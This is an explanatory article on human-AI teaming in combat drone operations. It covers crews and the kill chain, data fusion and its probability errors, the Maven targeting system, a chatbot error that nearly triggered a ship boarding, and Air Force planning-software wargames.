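# Human-AI teaming in combat drone operations: judgement, consequences and responsibility

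## Combat drones, their operators and the decisions they share

In human-AI teaming, people and software share the tasks of one operation. In combat drone operations, software can fly the aircraft, pick out vehicles and people in its video, merge that video with other reports, and propose what to attack and how. People set the aim of the mission, judge what the sensors show, weigh the harm an attack may do and answer for the outcome. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), armed forces want this help because sensors deliver more data than staff can review and because countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom struggle to recruit and keep personnel. They also want it for its speed, since some moments in air combat pass before a person can react. People disagree about how much of the decision to attack can move to software before the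 human part in it becomes a formality.

### The aircraft and the people behind them

The best-known armed drones are remotely piloted aircraft, which a crew flies from the ground and brings home after the mission. The American MQ-9 Reaper has a wingspan of 20 metres and carries up to eight laser-guided Hellfire missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. One crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a satellite link. British Reapers have a third crew member, a mission intelligence coordinator, according to Forces News' *Royal Air Force Reaper MQ-9A on Operation Shader*. Bentley's *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that if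 the link fails, the aircraft flies itself to a preset area and stays there until the crew regains control.

Most of the people involved in a drone patrol never touch the controls. For a 24-hour patrol of a single area, The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots and 14 sensor operators, but also 30 people to work on the video and 12 on intercepted signals. These analysts text the crew what they notice, and their messages can change the course of a mission. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs a case in which a Predator crew was following a group of vehicles in Afghanistan. The analysts reported a possible weapon on a man in a truck, and the pilot passed the sighting on at once. Two minutes later they reported at least one child near another vehicle, and the crew was less pleased with this report. American helicopters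 later fired on the vehicles and killed civilians.

A strike also needs people outside the crew. A Reaper pilot who spoke to Air Force Reserve Command described notifying a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs aircraft for troops on the ground. The controller seeks approval from the ground force commander, who works with a targeteer and a judge advocate. The targeteer estimates the damage to anything near the target, and the judge advocate, a military lawyer, checks whether the strike is legal.

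One-way attack drones carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they hit. They range from small quadcopters, which a soldier steers through video goggles from a few kilometres away, to large winged craft that fly hundreds of kilometres to programmed coordinates. Some, known as loitering munitions, circle over an area until a target appears. A small drone's team may consist of a pilot, a soldier who prepares the warhead and another who watches from a second drone, with a commander following the video at a nearby post. Legal advisers are rarely present for individual attacks, so the team receives legal advice mostly through its orders and training.

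Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. They are meant to fly themselves, carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction, and cost no more than about a third as much as an F-35 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, compared the fighter pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. The pilot might order the drones to fly in a certain direction and search for certain kinds of object. Enemark adds that because the pilot is close by, the radio link is short and therefore harder to jam, and commands arrive without the delay of a few seconds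 caused by a satellite link between continents.

This design puts a heavier load on one person. A fighter pilot managing several uncrewed jets takes on work that a Reaper mission divides among a pilot, a sensor operator and a room of analysts, and does it while flying in combat. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter. It is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, warned in the article that pilots could be overwhelmed by data unless the choices put to them become simple. A person or a program would have to simplify those choices.

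### From the Predator to the uncrewed wingman

The United States first armed the Predator, the Reaper's smaller forerunner, in 2001, and for years crews and analysts searched its video by eye. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to mark vehicles and people in drone footage for the analysts. Predators and Reapers had flown over Afghanistan and Iraq, where, as Enemark points out, nobody contested the airspace. But in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides jam radio links, and engineers have responded with software that can finish an attack when the operator loses the video feed. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions have used force without human approval in this last stage.

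In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered its first two uncrewed wingmen into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* (U.S. Air Force) sets a goal of over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). That month the service took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). It buys the software that flies the mission separately from the airframe, so that it can move one company's program onto another company's jet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and Vincent (2026) reported on its timetable in December in *Internal Pentagon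 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### One attack, from first sighting to damage report

In an invented example, a Reaper circles over a valley from which an armed group fired rockets at a town that morning. A lorry with a long shape under a tarpaulin is parked beside a farmhouse. Software draws a box around the lorry on the video and labels it a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. Two men are working at the back of the lorry. Nobody has seen who is in the house, and the lorry could drive off at any minute.

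The US armed forces plan most air attacks days ahead and put them on a daily schedule. They handle targets that appear during the day, such as a lorry, through what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls dynamic targeting, which they may have to complete in minutes. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which soldiers together call the kill chain. "Fix" means identifying the target and determining its position, and "target" includes both choosing a response and getting it approved. The steps can overlap. An armed drone that spots something itself may find and fix it at nearly the same time, and may attack without a long approval process.

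Before the **find** stage, commanders decide where the drone should look and what matters most. Software then scans the video and flags a lorry. An analyst or the sensor operator decides whether to look more closely, but they may never look at a vehicle that the software does not flag.

To identify the lorry, the crew turns its sensors on it, and software compares the video with radar, intercepted signals and earlier reports. The doctrine separates three levels of identification: whether something is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. The label "missile launcher" covers only the type. The same outline under a tarpaulin might be a drilling rig, and a real launcher might belong to an allied militia or have been broken for a year. A person still has to decide whether the identification is good enough under the rules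 of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may use weapons.

**Track.** Software can keep its box around the lorry as it moves. If trees hide the lorry, the crew may have to identify it again or restart the search. The sensor operator must notice if the box jumps to a different lorry.

Choosing a response can be the longest step. Staff match the aircraft and weapons within reach to the effect they want, check the no-strike list, and estimate the likely damage to the farmhouse. Software can calculate how far a blast will reach and rank the options. A commander has to weigh the danger to people in the house against the danger that the lorry will fire or escape, and may decide to keep watching.

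**Approve.** For the lorry, the request runs from the pilot through the controller to the ground force commander, with the targeteer and the lawyer advising. The air commander can delegate approval authority to subordinates or to an aircrew, with set conditions for releasing a weapon, while some sensitive targets need approval from above the commander of the whole force. According to a slide described in The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, President Obama approved each target, but not each strike, in the drone campaign outside declared war zones. Saying that a person approved a strike can therefore mean that they approved a name on a list weeks earlier or a picture on a screen moments before.

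**Strike.** The pilot releases the missile and the sensor operator holds a laser spot on the lorry. The missile's own electronics follow the spot. Creech Air Force Base's *Cleared hot* describes two ways to prevent the hit. The controller can call off the attack before release, or, if a civilian walks up while the missile is in the air, the sensor operator can move the laser to empty ground and the missile will follow it there. The operator of a one-way drone with terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last part of its attack, may have no way to stop or divert it once the radio link is lost.

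**Assess.** The drone stays overhead and records the result. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether the launcher was destroyed and who was hurt. A commander decides whether to strike again.

The whole chain can be quick even without AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike on 7 April 2003 that followed a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. Commanders redirected a bomber at 2.48, and it had struck the site by 3 p.m. American troops captured Hussein alive that December. The steps after the sighting were all fast, but none of them corrected the doubtful sighting. Software that shortens those steps does not solve this problem, and may leave less time to discover it.

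### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and decide on an attack, whatever equipment they use. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three duties that matter most for drones. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects; civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify the target and spare civilians.

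At the farmhouse, distinction depends on what the lorry is and who the two men are. If the lorry is a launcher, proportionality requires an estimate of who is in the house and a judgement of how much destroying one launcher would help. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Precautions might include making another pass for a better camera angle, using a smaller warhead, or waiting until the lorry is on an open road. Software can help with all of this, especially the physical estimates. It is harder to delegate decisions about whether the expected harm is "excessive" or a precaution is "feasible", because somebody must be ready to defend those judgements.

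### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People commonly sort weapons by the human's role in the decision to attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without further intervention once a person has switched it on.

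"Human in the loop" has a looser meaning in American policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it describes weapons that engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes missiles that guide themselves after launch. An official and a critic can therefore both ask for a human in the loop but have different weapons in mind. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a human in the loop.

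Much of the software in the farmhouse case fits none of these labels, since it fires nothing. It is decision-support software, which informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. Bode distinguishes three uses of such software. Descriptive software would gather the reports on the lorry into one display, predictive software would estimate the probability of a launch within the hour, and prescriptive software would recommend a Hellfire now over a bomb later. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, treats software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as part of the weapon system, because it may have determined the target before the drone attacks. A narrower view leaves this software out of the weapon system and treats everything before the commander's decision to approve the strike as advice.

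Enemark distinguishes functions that raise no serious ethical concern, such as take-off and navigation, from the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets. Much of what the software does in the lorry example falls between the two. If the commander approves the strike because the lorry is labelled "missile launcher", the damage estimate is low and the strike is first on a list of recommendations, a person has given the order, but software has supplied nearly all the reasons for it. Which parts of this decision can a machine take over, and which must stay with a person?

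## Data fusion: combining sensor reports into one picture

Data fusion software combines reports from several sensors and databases into one estimate of what is where. It produced the label on the farmhouse lorry, "missile launcher, 87 per cent". The crew sees the label but little of what went into it. The arithmetic behind such labels is simple enough to check by hand, and it shows how several reports can agree and still be wrong.

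### From pixels to a label

Fusion systems mostly follow the same steps. Software first processes each sensor's output separately to detect objects. In video, a neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle and gives it a confidence score. Radar measures distance and speed well but is often poor at identifying the type of vehicle. A radio receiver may show only that somebody is transmitting from a certain direction. Each detection becomes a short record with a position, a time, perhaps a type, and a margin of error.

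The software then works out which records concern the same object. It puts all the positions on one map and all the times on one clock. A lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so a radar report that arrives ten seconds late places it about 140 metres from where the camera shows it. To allow for this, the software predicts where each known object should be by now, ignores reports too far from the prediction, and matches the rest to objects so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. If two similar lorries pass each other at a crossroads, the software may swap them and then count evidence about one against the other.

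Once the software has matched the reports, it tracks the object. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts the object's next position and averages it with the next measurement, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. The weights are inversely proportional to the square of the error, so if the prediction is good to within 20 metres and the measurement to within 10, the measurement counts four times as much. The combined estimate is good to within about 9 metres, which is more precise than either input. Armed forces fuse data for this gain in precision, but it depends on the two errors being unrelated. If the same faulty satellite-navigation signal shifted both figures, averaging them would leave the shift in place.

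The software combines sensor reports to estimate where an object is and to identify what it is, which is harder. It then displays one symbol on a map with a label and a confidence level.

### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Start with the probability that the belief is true before the evidence arrives. Multiply it by the probability of getting this evidence if the belief is true, and divide by the probability of getting this evidence at all. If L means "this vehicle is a launcher" and F means "the detector flags it", the rule is:

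P(L | F) = P(F | L) × P(L) / P(F)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(L | F) is the probability that a vehicle is a launcher given that the detector has flagged it. P(F) includes correct flags and false alarms:

P(F) = P(F | L) × P(L) + P(F | not L) × P(not L)

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use the roads around the farmhouse and 10 of them are launchers. A detector in the drone's video software finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 launchers and 19.8 of the 990 other vehicles, so only 9.5 of its 29.3 flags, or about 32 per cent, are correct. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the detector finds 95 per cent of launchers.

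The flag is so unreliable because launchers are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, a flag from the same detector would be right 84 per cent of the time. If only one were, it would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

A radar then examines the vehicles that the video detector flagged. It is as accurate as the video detector, and its errors are independent, so it is no more likely to mistake a lorry for a launcher when the video detector has already done so. The radar flags about 9.0 of the 9.5 launchers but only 0.4 of the 19.8 false alarms. A vehicle that both sensors flag is therefore a launcher about 96 per cent of the time, but a force that waits for both flags will miss about one launcher in ten.

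Suppose instead that the second report comes from an intelligence office that ran the same software on the same video. The software flags the same 29.3 vehicles, including all 19.8 false alarms, so the probability stays at 32 per cent.

Real sensors often fall between these cases. A drilling rig that a camera mistakes for a launcher may also resemble one on radar, with about the same length and amount of metal. The table shows how different second reports affect the 32 per cent figure.

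| Second report on a vehicle that the video detector has flagged | Probability that it is a launcher |
|---|---|
| Independent radar also flags it | 96% |
| Radar also flags it, but half of the camera's false alarms fool the radar too | 48% |
| Copy of the first report | 32% |
| Independent radar does not flag it | 2% |

The 87 per cent on the crew's screen may overstate the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. A detector is well calibrated if about 87 per cent of the objects it scores at 87 per cent are correctly labelled. But engineers measure this on a test set, which often contains a far higher proportion of launchers than a real road does. If half the vehicles in the test set were launchers, a score of 87 per cent would correspond to a probability of only about 6 per cent on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher.

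The crew also knows about the morning's rocket fire, which the fused picture does not include. If one launcher is hidden among only 20 lorries there, the same score means about a 26 per cent chance that the lorry it flags is the launcher. Whoever sets the starting probability strongly influences the result, and the screen may not show the value they chose.

### How a fused picture goes wrong

The software may not recognise a copied report as a copy. If it treated the intelligence office's report as independent, it would display a probability of 96 per cent when the correct figure was 32 per cent, and another copy would raise the display to 99.9 per cent. Copies are easy to miss because they arrive by different routes. For example, an analyst watches a drone's video and writes a report, the report goes into a database, and a day later the crew receives it as apparent confirmation from intelligence.

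One remedy for double counting is to give each original observation an identifier and count it once, however many reports repeat it. This is harder when agencies or allies remove a report's origin to protect their sources. Identifiers also do not help if two detectors make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on the same footage.

Old records cause a different problem, because a crew that sees an entry without its date may treat it as current. A database might list the farmhouse as "unoccupied", based on a survey from two years ago, although a family has since moved in. If a tenth of the buildings on a target list change their use each year, fewer than half of the entries are still right after seven years, even if all of them were right at the start. Live video can correct the farmhouse entry only if somebody looks for signs that people live there, such as a washing line,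 which a detector built to find vehicles will not flag.

Preliminary findings suggested that the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 used coordinates based on outdated intelligence, according to Air Force Times. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that the software company Palantir later upgraded its targeting system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. Rechecking can catch a contradiction between two records, but if every record is equally old, somebody has to collect new information. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said the targeting career field withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands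 of targets*.

The basis for a report's confidence can also get lost as the report passes up the chain of command. An analyst who writes "possible launcher, one source, partly hidden" gives the commander a reason to be careful. If the next summary shortens this to "launcher", nobody further up will see that reason unless they go back to the original report. Software can shorten reports in this way much faster than people can, and in well-written prose.

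### The Chinese ship

A case of this kind nearly led to an armed boarding in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the case on CNN in September. A report had circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

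The report's author, an analyst at Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The account rests on unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

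As far as anyone has reported, no drone took part, but the same thing could happen to a report about a lorry. One chatbot had drawn the connection between the manifest, public information and intercepted signals, so a reader was relying on a single inference, even though these look like three kinds of evidence that support each other. The standard format then hid the chatbot's role. Engineers can test a launcher detector on thousands of vehicles to measure the error rates that Bayes' rule requires, but there was no comparable rate for a single answer about one ship's cargo. A commander therefore could not calculate how much weight to give the report.

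Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants.

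Checking the original intelligence exposed the error, but only after the aircraft had taken off. Some parts of the force would probably not have made the same check. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, organisations across the US military and intelligence services use different AI systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

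### The Maven Smart System

The best-known military fusion system grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for searching drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the system's two main parts. Algorithms trained on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery detect objects in new footage, and Palantir's Maven Smart System brings the feeds together in one display and supports decisions about targets.

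Maven takes in video, still images, radar and radio signals, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. It detects and classifies people, vehicles and equipment, maps their positions, and sorts them into friendly forces, enemies and civilians. Sandboxx reports that Maven uses more than 150 kinds of sensor, while Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* mentions nine major sensing systems. These figures probably refer to different things.

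Sorting people into enemies and civilians requires much more inference than finding a vehicle, because the distinction may depend on what a person is doing and for whom, which a picture may not show. The software can estimate who is an enemy from location, movement and equipment, but a crew that sees the word "enemy" on the screen might mistake that estimate for an identification.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, an August 2024 brief by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief is also the source of a widely repeated claim, summarised in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), that about 20 people with Maven performed comparably to an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more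 than 2,000. That cell, which handled urgent targets, was "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history", according to the brief's text in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, the corps achieved its result in exercises, whereas the older cell worked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim is about efficiency, and does not establish that the 20 people would identify targets as accurately in combat or that their choices would harm fewer civilians. The number of people in the cell also does not show how many others keep the underlying records up to date.

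The brief set a goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Some tactical decisions are trivial and need no more than that, but 72 seconds would leave little time to question where a label came from.

These figures are out of date, because the United States has since used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. At that pace, even a small rate of false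 labels can produce many mistaken attacks. If 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 targets would have been struck by mistake.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of Maven argue that better identification protects civilians, while critics fear that it leads to more attacks on weaker evidence. This dispute is hard to settle from single strikes, as a case from Syria shows. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi, whose account of Maven's role comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, links this to an attack that killed two men and left a third, Barakat, without his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected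 his claim. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but such a detection is no evidence that the people inside are fighters.

In November 2026 Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm from air strikes, published Shabibi's study of a longer period together with The Intercept. Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so the study could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

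| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the comparison is between roughly nine such strikes and a little over thirty, and with numbers this small the rise could be chance.

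The software may have contributed to both changes. The rise in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. Its early detectors were also poor. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts their accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

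But any of several other changes at about the same time could have produced more strikes and more deaths without new software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Obama administration had already begun loosening the rules in 2016, when it allowed strikes to protect American and African troops fighting the armed group al-Shabab, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*.

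Comparing two periods cannot separate these causes. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. This also makes it hard to test the claim that Maven protects civilians. The study found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but it did not rule this out, because harm might have risen even more without Maven.

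Palantir replied to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and their article contains no reply from the Pentagon. The US military's count for Somalia had been far lower than Airwars's. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids there, a woman and a child hit by an air strike in April 2018. Internal documents showed that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

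The military may not hold the records that a better study would need. In March 2026, Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about a student killed in an American strike in Iraq, and a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, the military cannot work out how often Maven's labels were wrong in the strikes that followed from them, and a commander who sees 87 per cent on a screen cannot use past strikes to judge how far to trust that figure.

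## Courses of action: plans proposed by software

Once a crew accepts that the lorry beside the farmhouse is a launcher, somebody has to choose a course of action, a plan that sets which aircraft will attack it, with which weapon, by which route and when. Military staffs usually write a few such plans by hand, and the commander picks one. Planning software can write hundreds in the same time. People's work then shifts from writing plans to checking them, and checking one carefully can take longer than the software took to write them all.

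### How planning software works

Planning software starts from a goal it can test, such as "launcher destroyed by 14.00". People or other programs supply a list of the available aircraft, with the position, fuel and weapons of each. They also supply constraints that no plan may break, such as that an aircraft must have enough fuel to get home. The software combines aircraft, weapons, routes and times, discards the combinations that break a constraint, and ranks the rest by a score.

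The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of targets. Six aircraft, four weapons, five routes and ten start times give 1,200 ways to attack one lorry, and about 1.7 billion ways to attack three. The software avoids examining most of them. If an aircraft cannot reach the valley by 14.00, the software drops every plan that uses it. The software can also start with a reasonable plan, change one part at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a systematic search of this kind for ground battles, which could show a commander results one by one as it runs. Some newer systems draft plans with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026).

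Somebody has to choose the score. In Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), the US Air Force wanted each possible path rated by its usefulness to the mission, its cost and its risk. A much simpler formula is enough to show how scoring works. Here a plan earns up to 100 points for its chance of destroying the launcher and loses one point for every minute until impact:

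Score = 100 × P(launcher destroyed) − minutes until impact

The table applies this formula to three invented plans, first under a clear sky and then under low cloud.

| Plan | Minutes until impact | Chance of success, clear sky | Score, clear sky | Chance of success, low cloud | Score, low cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared-guided missile from a high-flying fighter | 10 | 90% | 80 | 20% | 10 |
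| Laser-guided missile from a Reaper below the cloud | 5 | 80% | 75 | 80% | 75 |
| Satellite-guided bomb from a second fighter | 25 | 85% | 60 | 85% | 60 |

Thick cloud blocks the heat that an infrared-guided missile homes in on. If the software has no data about the cloud, it will rank a plan using this missile first, with 80 points when it should get 10. The plan's fuel, route and timing are all correct, so it looks sound to anyone who does not think of the weather.

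The formula also leaves out the people in the farmhouse. A bigger bomb would score higher because it would be more likely to destroy the launcher, even if it also brought down the house. The plan would then work as intended and still do something the commander did not want. Adding a penalty for civilian deaths would change the ranking, but somebody would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

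Considering more plans can make an omission in the data more dangerous. Suppose one possible plan in 100 has a hidden flaw that also improves its score, such as a short cut through a storm missing from the data. A staff that writes three plans has about a 3 per cent chance of including such a plan. Software that tries 300 has a 95 per cent chance, and it will tend to rank the flawed plan near the top because the short cut saves time.

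### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has tested this kind of software in a wargame series in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a control centre or a radar plane. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that battle managers first work through a simulated operation with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then have two weeks to write programs that help, and the battle managers try these in similar scenarios.

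Officers have described the purpose in different ways. After a forerunner in September 2024, Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team behind the series, was pleased that some programs "made the decision for the human", according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that by the following summer the stated goal was an AI staff officer that drafts plans, while people give any orders to use lethal force.

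**DASH-1** took place in April 2025 with American and Canadian battle managers, four company teams and one Air Force coding team. The software had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the main account, and it comes from the public affairs office of the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing. With the software, average decision time fell to a seventh and the number of valid solutions tripled, while the software made errors about as often as people did. But the battle managers did the run without software first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

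**DASH-2**, in July, had a narrower task. Six company teams and one Air Force team wrote programs to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. The best-known result comes from Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes.

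By those figures, the software was 120 times as fast and produced about three times as many plans. But Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that it was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been measuring different things. Ohlund also said that two companies had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

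The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. General Claude said that some plans were not viable, such as using an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. A person would have considered the weather without being told to, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some of the software's answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given it any weather variables.

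**DASH-3**, held in September, required complete plans. British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. Seven teams wrote software to work out what support an attack would need, such as refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance, and when each aircraft had to arrive. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. The simulation still could not represent weather fully, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. The experiment therefore did not fully test whether the developers had fixed the weakness that DASH-2 exposed.

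### What 97 per cent measures

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several systems, while the 48 per cent is for the people as a group. The published accounts do not give scores for the other systems or for the best human crew. To prepare, the winning company had adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing material and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use, Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

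The people worked under worse conditions than the software. They had about 20 pages to absorb and one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered the new information, whereas "the computer does not forget". The result is relevant to real wars, which also overload junior staff with unfamiliar problems, but it does not show how the software would compare with an experienced crew on a familiar task.

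The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The people and the programs received the same tables, which listed missiles and jammers and the probability that each would defeat a given target. If the judges also relied on those tables, "viable" meant that a plan fitted the data. Data about a real enemy could be wrong, and a program that followed the tables perfectly would then repeat the errors in every plan.

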